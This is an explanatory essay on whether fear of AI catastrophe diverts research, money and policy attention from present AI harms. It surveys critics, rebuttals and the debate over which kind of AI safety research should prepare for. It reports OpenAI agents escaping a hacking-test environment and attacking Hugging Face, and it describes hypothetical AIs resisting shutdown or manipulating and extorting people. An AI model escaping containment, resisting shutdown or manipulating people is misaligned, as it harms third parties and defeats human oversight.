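# Does concern about AI catastrophe divert attention from more important research?

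## What the objection says and where it came from

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) compete, or believe they compete, for the same grants, news coverage and committee hearings. Since at least 2015, critics have objected that fear of an AI catastrophe draws research, money, publicity and law-making towards the wrong problems. Their opponents answer that other work loses nothing, or that the loss is worth it.

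Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, though definitions vary widely. The science writer Philip Ball says in Prospect that AGI is typically defined as the ability to perform any cognitive task at least as well as the average human, but he complains that people who use this definition leave out empathy and emotional intelligence when pressed. Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An irreversible tyranny could therefore count even if everyone survived it. Present harms are those that deployed AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, job loss and damage to users' mental health.

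Two research communities study these dangers. AI safety researchers mostly study severe risks, especially loss of human control over advanced systems, while AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms. Several of the best-known critics belong to neither community, so the dispute is not only between the two.

### Three complaints under one name

The most common complaint is that concern about catastrophe takes effort away from addressing present harms. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Mollick grants that people should worry about the apocalypse, but objects that everything else then goes undiscussed, especially how policy should respond to AI's effect on jobs.

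Critics who make this complaint disagree about which harms are neglected. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned researchers in a keynote speech that they focus too much on AGI. When an audience member objected that the immediate risks she had raised, such as chatbot addiction, were already familiar, she replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction". So Mollick thinks the extinction debate draws attention away from jobs, while Tufekci sees jobs as half of the debate that draws attention away from other harms.

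Another objection is that, although advanced AI may need safety research, researchers are preparing for the wrong kind of system. An essay in Tech Policy Press in October 2025 objected that people who discuss AI risk treat all AI as large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained on large amounts of text that underlie today's leading systems. If the dangerous system works on other principles, some of what researchers learn about controlling LLMs may not apply to it.

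Other critics say that researchers should not organise their work around AGI at all. Newport, writing in September 2026, blamed the harms of LLM research on "reckless experiments motivated by the pursuit of superintelligence" and urged the laboratories to build useful products under ordinary safety protocols. Ball argues in Prospect that the real successes of recent years came from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. This criticism applies to the companies that build AI at least as much as to the people who worry about it.

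A person can make any one of these complaints without the others. For example, someone who expects a successor to LLMs to reach superintelligence soon has good reason to say that safety research is preparing for the wrong system, but no reason to say that it should turn to present harms.

### From Mars to the dispute of September 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and by early 2015 Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were publicly warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu, gave what became a standard reply in an interview with the outlet Fusion. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said colonists might one day die of pollution there, but "it's just not productive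 to work on that right now". Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) dates the interview to 27 February 2015, and Splinter's *The case against killer robots* preserves the text.

Strictly speaking, that remark concerns only what Ng should do with his own time. A year later, Fortune (2016) reported that he still had no objection to other people forming committees on the subject, so long as he did not have to sit on one. He made the charge that others lose out in a written answer from his Baidu years, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", and he named job displacement as the most notable problem AI would really cause. He gave no example of a misallocated budget. By March 2017 he also suspected a motive behind the hype about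 evil AI, which Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported he saw as serving to whitewash job displacement.

In the 2015 interview, Ng estimated that evil AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. That estimate looks much weaker after the past year's advances in autonomous action and hacking, but his complaint about jobs has lasted, and Mollick made nearly the same one in November 2026.

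Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected the objections a few years later. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted them into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. He lists five "Priorities Objections":

- Superintelligence is too far off to justify spending on it now.
- AGI will turn into superintelligence gradually (a "soft takeoff"), which will leave time to prepare.
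- Nobody can see a path from current AI to AGI.
- Short-term problems such as algorithmic bias, unemployment and lack of transparency should come before AGI safety.
- Something outside AI, such as climate change, pandemics or social injustice, matters more.

Yampolskiy answers the objections about timing by saying that safety methods may take even longer to develop than superintelligence, and that prudent people prepare for the worst case. He answers the objection about climate change and pandemics by saying that a safe superintelligence might solve those problems too. He gives no separate answer to the objection about short-term AI problems, which now dominates the dispute, and only remarks that it resembles the one about climate change. Yampolskiy also takes a side in the argument, likening those who deny AI risk to those who deny climate change, so his taxonomy is more useful as a catalogue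 of objections than as a judgement on them.

The argument reached the general public in 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. The backlash followed within months. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and called these the real threat.

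Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) address the charge of distraction directly in *AI Risk Skepticism*, the successor to Yampolskiy's survey, published the same year. They call the scarcity of attention a "false appearance", arguing that AI safety is not an either-or matter and that people who learn of one danger become more alert to similar ones. They offer no measurements to support this. Against Ng, they quote the reply that humanity already spends enormous sums on more capable AI, so a fairer comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe, drink or eat. For the sceptics, they quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI with engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

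In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, replied that the signatories were helping to justify a fantasy while a deepfake video was disrupting the Irish presidential election. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote that people had stopped talking about the end of the world. The charge of distraction continued even so, and in May the linguist Emily Bender accused AI companies of using frightening claims to divert attention from environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

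The lull ended on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the post at over 110 million views the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, also responded, and Fortune (2026) described both men as confirming some of Coxon's assertions. Days later, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to "pace" the most advanced AI.

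Critics also responded quickly. On 10 September, Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse. Ball (2026) published *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* four days later. At the end of the month, the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) said that such warnings distract from job losses and the environmental damage of data centres.

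### A causal claim and a claim about value

All three complaints depend on two claims, but critics often state one and leave the other implicit. The diversion claim is that attention to one AI risk reduces attention or resources for something else. The priority claim is that an extra unit of effort does more good on one problem than on another.

Critics who point to present harms must show that talk of extinction takes money or attention away from people who fight wrongful arrests, and that it would have done more good there. Showing that the talk is silly is not enough. Those who say that safety research prepares for the wrong system must likewise show that its researchers would otherwise do something more useful, perhaps on the kind of system that will arrive. Those who reject AGI as a goal must show that pursuing it draws talent and computing power from better projects, such as specialised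 scientific tools.

Some simple arithmetic, which comes from none of the authors above and serves only as an illustration, shows how the two claims combine. Let A be catastrophic risk and B the problem that supposedly loses out. Write v_A for the good that one more unit of attention does on A, and v_B for the good that it does on B. The displacement rate d is the number of units that B loses for each unit that A gains. One unit of attention to A then has the net value

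v_A − d × v_B

If d = 0.2, B loses one unit for every five that A gains. Attention to A then does net harm only if a unit spent on B is worth more than five times as much as a unit spent on A (0.2 × v_B > v_A). A critic who thinks work on present harms is three times as valuable as work on extinction would have to accept that attention to extinction still does some net good, since 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4.

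| Displacement rate d | Attention to A does net harm if | Net value when v_A = 1 and v_B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v_B is more than v_A | −2 |
| 0.5 | v_B is more than twice v_A | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | v_B is more than five times v_A | 0.4 |
| 0 | never | 1 |
| −0.2 | never | 1.6 |

If d = 1, every unit A gains comes out of B, and the two sides can disagree only about the priority claim. If d is negative, B gains when A gains. Attention to A is then a benefit even to someone who cares only about B, and the more B matters, the larger the benefit. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are in effect claiming that d is negative when they say that exposing one danger makes people alert to others.

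In the table, v_A is positive, but some critics would dispute that. If researchers are preparing for a system that nobody will ever build, v_A is close to zero and even slight displacement produces a net loss, so this complaint can succeed at values of d where the complaint about present harms would fail. Marcus goes further, in effect making v_A negative. He thinks a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time they hear that AI could kill everyone. If he is right, the warnings do harm even at d = 0, so the objection is no longer about diversion.

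Saying that work on A does net harm is also a much more serious criticism than saying that it is second best. If v_B is three times v_A and d is 0.2, a donor should still choose B, but the attention that A already receives is doing some good.

### What A can take from B

"Attention" covers several resources, and d need not be the same for any two of them.

Public concern is the kind of attention that can expand most easily. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that much of the backlash against AI had centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres until Coxon quit. Fear of extinction may since have displaced those worries or added to them. One person can easily hold both, and either could feed a general distrust of AI.

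Legislators' time is closer to fixed. The Los Angeles Times describes politicians rushing to propose curbs on AI research, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Jack Stilgoe, a science-policy scholar at University College London whom Ball quotes in Prospect, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" will leave today's technology ungoverned. But d can still be less than 1 when time is limited, because the hour that a committee gives to superintelligence may come from farm subsidies rather than from present harms.

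The same goes for money. Marcus guesses that the people he calls "Doomers" have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. How much of that money B has lost depends on what the donors would have funded instead, which the total doesn't show.

Researchers' careers look like the clearest case of one-for-one loss, since a person can't write two dissertations at once. In 2017 Ng called talent the scarcest resource in AI, though he was talking about businesses. But the loss depends on what the person would otherwise have done, and many who now work on AI safety might have built commercial products rather than studied discrimination or fraud. If they would have worked on present harms, the loss can last for decades, because researchers usually change specialism more slowly than news coverage changes topic.

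## The case for putting present harms first

The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of the paper's authors, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, distanced themselves from the letter within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's better recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, sets out the position that later critics have built on. It argues that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulators should work on transparency, accountability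 and preventing exploitative labour.

Soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, left Google to warn about AI. He said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company it was stunning that anyone would say this of harms that fall hardest on Black people, women and disabled people. She also complained that Hinton hadn't shown up years earlier, when Gebru and others were taking real risks to restrain technology companies.

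Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing racial bias in facial recognition, criticised the focus on existential risk in her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, where she wrote about lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) fault her for not separating these clearly, though a critic of the focus on existential risk can reasonably answer that they all concern people whom AI could kill without being superintelligent. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature demanded that people "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in a hostile reply, *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly 2023).

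Few of the critics want all research on extinction to stop. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the outsized attention AGI receives. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks while still working to understand the existential one. This moderate position is harder to answer than the claim that the risk of extinction is imaginary, because it can be right even if the danger is real.

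### How warnings could crowd out other work

Critics describe at least four ways that concern about AI catastrophe diverts attention from present harms, and the simplest is that attention is finite. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and money goes to whatever society calls a priority. People also take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so attention concentrates on the same issues. Calling extinction a global priority therefore takes attention and resources from privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. The essay compares extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, on which societies spend little because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

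Finite attention alone can't favour one side, since an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. Richards and colleagues therefore argue that putting existential risk first may impair work on known risks, but that "the converse is not true". They reason that work on today's systems also blocks the routes to a later catastrophe. For instance, a superintelligence might have to manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it, and defences against today's AI-assisted scams would make that harder. On their account, the displacement rate depends on the direction, because work on present harms takes little away from work on extinction, or even helps it.

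However, they weaken the case for this asymmetry by granting that some research on existential risk has immediate benefits, such as methods for detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems. If work on each problem also helps with the other, the asymmetry is a matter of degree, and the essay does not measure it.

Talk of catastrophe could also make people care less about present harms such as algorithmic bias, even if they follow the news about them as closely as before. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on BMJ's Journal of Medical Ethics blog, argues that misinformation and privacy hazards look trivial beside human annihilation. This effect is plausible, but a survey experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such drop in concern.

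A second mechanism is companies' power to choose which risks people discuss. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, O'Sullivan describes how executives who build AI warn that it may become uncontrollable, which turns questions about sacked workers, surveillance and bias into technical puzzles about controlling a future mind that ordinary citizens supposedly can't understand. Lawmakers then turn to the people who build the systems, who say that the job requires enormous capital, light regulation and decisions by a few. Bender complains in Prospect that journalists treat insiders as the experts in the same way, believing enthusiasts and doomers alike too readily and putting outside critics in a "sceptics box".

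Loi and colleagues explain why a company might prefer research on AI catastrophe to research on other subjects. If AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if AI wipes out humanity, profits will no longer matter. But a finding that the company's product discriminates against job applicants could cost it money this year.

The critics' best recent example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and attacked the platform. Ball objects to widespread news reports that the AI had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and inadvertently left the system a route to the internet. In her view, the story was about a company's poor security. But people who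 fear loss of control can accept all of this, because careless companies are a large part of what they fear.

Warnings may also advertise the product. Ball suspects that alarm can become "a kind of salesmanship", since a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. The argument is that investors then pay for that power, and customers use the technology where it isn't ready. On the last point, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged its use in war and health care. The first step, that alarm helps sell AI, is the doubtful one. Companies can exaggerate without mentioning extinction. Ball himself cites the forecast by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which seems a better sales pitch than a warning of extinction.

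Finally, fear of future systems may produce rules that apply only to them. O'Sullivan's main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It mentioned discrimination and labour, but its strongest duties fell on companies developing models above set thresholds of computing power. These duties do not help an Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device monitors her bathroom breaks. Richards and colleagues add that rules for future systems can obstruct the regulation of present ones. Limits on openly releasing models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies monopolise it.

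The mechanism is sound, but O'Sullivan's example was out of date when the essay appeared. President Trump had revoked the order almost a year earlier, in January 2025, and Brookings notes that policymakers at the Paris summit that year had already shifted their focus away from existential risk.

### Harms that people can measure

Critics also argue that, whether or not these mechanisms operate, present harms are easier to study. Researchers can document them, find the people who suffer them and check whether a remedy works, which they can't do for an extinction that hasn't happened. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, a 2023 article by Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, calls the focus on imagined long-term risks a disservice to people and the planet. It cites an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, but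 says nobody knows AI's full environmental impact because the necessary data aren't public. Measuring even present harms therefore depends on what companies disclose, which is one reason these critics keep asking for transparency.

Present harms can be severe. Jacobin, citing a CNN report, says that in the spring of 2026 a US military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot invented components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board the ship. Military planes had taken off before officials discovered the mistake. Jacobin also blames misplaced trust in Maven, an AI tool made by Palantir, for some of the decisions that led to an American strike on a school in Iran. It says that staff used Maven to choose targets in minutes rather than hours, and assumed that the tool would catch errors. The ship incident blurs the distinction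 between present harms and catastrophic risks, because an ordinary chatbot's error could have led to a war between nuclear powers.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, has a table that classes job displacement, bias and the concentration of power as "observable" risks, and superintelligence that escapes human control as a "speculative" one. But the two categories overlap. His figure for job displacement, 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast, not a count of people who have lost work. His claim that nothing like autonomous strategic behaviour had ever appeared is also hard to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face, a real event that provides some evidence about loss of control.

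The better form of the argument is about false precision. Loi and colleagues object to calculations that multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people, so that no present harm can ever matter as much. The 1% comes from asking experts for their personal judgement about an unprecedented event, whereas the probability of a coin landing heads is estimated from many tosses. Ball makes the same complaint about Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and asks why nobody was curious how Hubinger had arrived at it.

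This is a good reason to distrust the exact number, but a poor reason to treat the danger as zero. Price and Connelly object that the Nature editorial failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. If people follow its advice and it is wrong, everything could be lost. How well people can measure a harm is also a poor guide to its size. It is a better guide to how much good the next hour of work might do, because people can learn from their mistakes when they can see the results.

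Loi and colleagues have two further arguments that don't depend on extinction being unlikely. One is that people have rights that a large enough benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh. A man arrested because facial recognition software misidentified him has a claim against those responsible, whatever the expected value of alignment research. The other is that human rights violations can erode democracy, which weakens societies' ability to cooperate and so leaves them unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this chain about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They suspect that researchers neglect it because it is harder to model, but concede that this suspicion needs empirical research. The first argument will persuade only people who think rights limit how far benefits can be added up, but for them it settles what governments owe the victims.

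### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues turned the charge of diversion into a formal argument and examined each part. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the pause letter, so the group isn't disinterested. They set the argument out as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
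   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The questions for each effect are whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would divert attention or resources from present harms.

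Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings caused this growth, and suggest that the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Their account of how the boom began is convincing, but it doesn't rule out that warnings added to it later. They also say that more investment could support work on present problems. This is possible, but money for building AI doesn't automatically pay for repairing the damage it does.

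Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside executives. Executives owe their influence to the money and power they already had, and tobacco and energy executives have long dominated policy discussions while playing down risks. This reply is strong. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who argue for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they see this as normal behaviour in a profitable industry. In their view, talk of existential risk gives regulators more reason to act now.

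Their weakest evidence is for the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate output from its image generator "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. They also cite a July 2024 whistleblower complaint alleging that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. The Google case shows that a company reacts when its product embarrasses it. The OpenAI case concerns what employees may disclose, and a company can silence its staff about particular dangers while its chief executive talks about extinction in general. A proper test would count the risks companies raise in speeches and testimony to legislators.

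On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues point to Biden's order, which also covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. Two years later this evidence is dated, and it came from only one governor and one president. The veto also helps their case less than they suggest, because legislators had already spent time on the bill and passed it. But the veto weakens the critics' case too. One of Newsom's objections was that the bill left out smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. Worry about other risks thus helped defeat a bill on catastrophe, which is the kind of displacement that Richards and colleagues say doesn't happen.

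Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum and citing suggestive data that Erich Grunewald collected in 2023. They concede that some distraction may still occur. For example, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data might deserve priority if present harms matter most, but it might do little against an existential risk. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

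That is a fair description of the critics' evidence, but the reconstruction makes their task unnecessarily hard. It asserts all four effects together, whereas critics need only one of them to be real. It also omits finite attention, a mechanism that doesn't depend on hype, scheming by executives or badly aimed laws. This mechanism can matter even if attention isn't always zero-sum, because a low displacement rate can still mean a net loss if work on present harms is valuable enough.

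### Do the companies behave as the critics expect?

The two versions of the charge about corporate motive predict different behaviour. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* points out that OpenAI's competitors can replicate ChatGPT from published research, and that many prominent people who call for regulation have ties to established AI companies. If those companies want rules that keep newcomers out, they should welcome strict laws against catastrophic risk. If O'Sullivan is right, they should instead talk about catastrophe in general terms and resist binding oversight.

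Senate Bill 1047 was a good test, because it would have imposed binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it. Their opposition is strong evidence against the first version and is consistent with the second.

O'Sullivan's version does not easily explain why some companies don't warn at all. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have all dismissed the danger of an AI takeover, though their companies had at least as much to gain from impressing investors. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserve full attention and doubted the speculative predictions. The critics say something similar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay on finite attention, is a vice president at Google. If a corporate interest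 were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit some arguments on both sides.

The timing doesn't fit neatly either. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product to sell, he was saying that he didn't think humans would go extinct. An advertiser would normally make the more dramatic claim once there was a product to sell. However, the early warnings may have helped OpenAI attract money and staff when it most needed them, so the marketing motive could have been real for a few years and then faded. Hinton, who warns of extinction himself, said in March 2026 that technology companies were concentrating on short-term profits and not on where AI ultimately leads (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies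 aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*).

In September 2026 Dario Amodei's call to "pace" the most advanced AI split the industry. ANI reported that Altman agreed with it, while ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Such a call is weak evidence of good faith, because a slowdown that binds everybody would also stop competitors from catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Giving up a product is stronger evidence, because it is an expensive thing to do just for publicity. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and O'Sullivan objects that the companies have made themselves the judges of what is safe.

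Ball's position is more defensible than O'Sullivan's. Ball believes that Jacob Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, and he doesn't think most such claims are purely cynical marketing. This doesn't weaken his argument, because a sincere warning can impress investors and distract legislators as much as a cynical one. O'Sullivan calls the companies' sleight of hand "neither accidental nor benign", which requires proof of intent, and the companies' mixed record doesn't provide it.

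## The case that safety research prepares for the wrong kind of AI

Other critics accept that advanced AI could be dangerous but doubt that today's safety research would help. They give at least four reasons, some of which conflict. For example, one complaint is that safety researchers built their theories without anything like an LLM in mind, and another is that they now study almost nothing but LLMs.

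### Airbags before cars

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared AGI safety mechanisms with airbags designed before cars, but his point was narrower than the comparison suggests. In the full remark, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he objects to designing specific mechanisms against a threat that nobody can yet describe. He does not object to raising awareness or "scoping out possibilities".

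*Conversation with Michael Littman* (Kaufman 2017) reports that Littman expected people to build AGI eventually, but thought many breakthroughs were still needed, so nobody could do productive work on its risks. He also worried that risk researchers were making deductions that were consistent with one another but that nobody tested against the world. He liked research on telling machines more precisely what people want, and worked on it himself, but he valued it for its use in existing systems and didn't expect it to help with AGI.

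Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came up with the reply to Andrew Ng about moving everyone to Mars without planning what they will breathe. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he also argues, as Yampolskiy does, that a solution may take a long time to develop. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Russell didn't think superintelligence was close. In Dafoe and Russell's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he says he answered "more than 25 years" when surveyed.

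The asteroid comparison is a good answer to Ng, who said that the danger was far away, but a weaker one to Littman. His complaint was that we don't know what future AI will be like, whereas astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path.

A 2026 essay in the newsletter Strange Cosmos, *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, makes the argument from ignorance better than Littman did. It imagines people in the 1890s who correctly fear that someone will invent bombs able to destroy cities, and who want to prevent accidental detonations. Without nuclear physics, they could do almost nothing. The essay suggests that by the 1940s, people's ability to reduce the risk was millions of times greater. It proposes initially spending at most a few million dollars on academics to investigate from scratch whether AGI is dangerous, and spending more if they find evidence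 that it is. Asteroid scientists do something similar, since their largest project is a telescope for finding threats.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already put a limit in 2016 on how much this kind of ignorance can reduce the value of research. Suppose researchers can list the possible designs for AGI and give the most likely one a probability of 25%. If they prepare for that design and guess wrong, their work is wasted. But its expected value is still a quarter of what it would be if they knew the design, so knowing would make them at most four times as productive. In general, the limit is 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. Knowing the design could make research a million times more productive only if even the most likely design had no more than a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

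Christiano's limit doesn't apply if even a correct guess gives researchers nothing to work on, as in the 1890s. Researchers in 2026 have powerful AI systems to experiment on, so the bomb comparison holds only if those systems have almost nothing to do with AGI.

### Theories written before LLMs

Early writers on AI catastrophe had no such systems, so they reasoned about an idealised agent, a machine that has a fixed goal and chooses whatever actions best achieve it. Russell uses the standard example of a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible. It would resist being switched off, because it can't make paper clips when it is off.

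According to the essay *Set Sail For Fail?*, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in 2019 that most of this work predated the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises his view that the arguments rest on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments, and often assume that a single system will suddenly become far more capable. LLMs fit this picture badly because developers begin by training them to predict human text and don't give them one goal to pursue at any cost.

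Christiano's alternative, published in November 2016, was to start from the methods that AI developers already used. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour, built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He expected developers to build it with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score. But developers can write down a score for profit, not for everything people want. Christiano imagined such a system running a business, where it might sell cheaper widgets but might also manipulate governments and extort rivals if that were profitable.

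Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10% and argued that it should be the largest focus of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that produced much of the idealised theory, thought nobody could align prosaic AGI without understanding intelligence far more deeply. Christiano replied that nobody had come close to proving this. If it were true, he argued, the world needed to know, because countries and companies would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

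The field moved in his direction. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote an agenda for MIRI with eight research areas on machine-learning systems. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) rebuilt the case for catastrophe around how developers might realistically train an AGI, instead of around an idealised maximiser.

The complaint about idealised agents is therefore fair to much of the early theory but no longer describes the field. Christiano's guess was only partly right, because he expected most of AI's abilities to come from reinforcement learning, and LLMs got most of theirs from imitating text. Safety researchers also exposed themselves to the opposite objection when they turned to the systems that existed, namely that those systems are a dead end.

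### If LLMs are a dead end

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). According to Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, whereas Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Newport wrote in September 2026 that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away", and that making LLMs larger won't be nearly enough. LLM companies answer that their models will find the missing innovations by programming better versions of themselves. Newport dismisses this as an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

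Newport concludes that people should expect more hacking incidents, not a catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that learns as the brain does, agrees with him about LLMs but is far more frightened. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from the human cortex, which Byrnes regards as a fairly uniform learning mechanism. Humans invented farming, science and rockets using one brain design, which is simple enough for a small genome to specify. Byrnes infers that a simple and very powerful learning algorithm must exist, and he thinks LLM developers are using enormous amounts of computing power and engineering to compensate for not having it.

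He thinks that once someone finds it, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. He expects that getting from the first version that impresses anyone to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research over two years, perhaps much less. He estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance treat LLMs as the start of a smooth path to superintelligence, which would leave most safety researchers unprepared. He admits that he could be wrong, and doesn't want to discourage people from planning for LLMs that do reach superintelligence.

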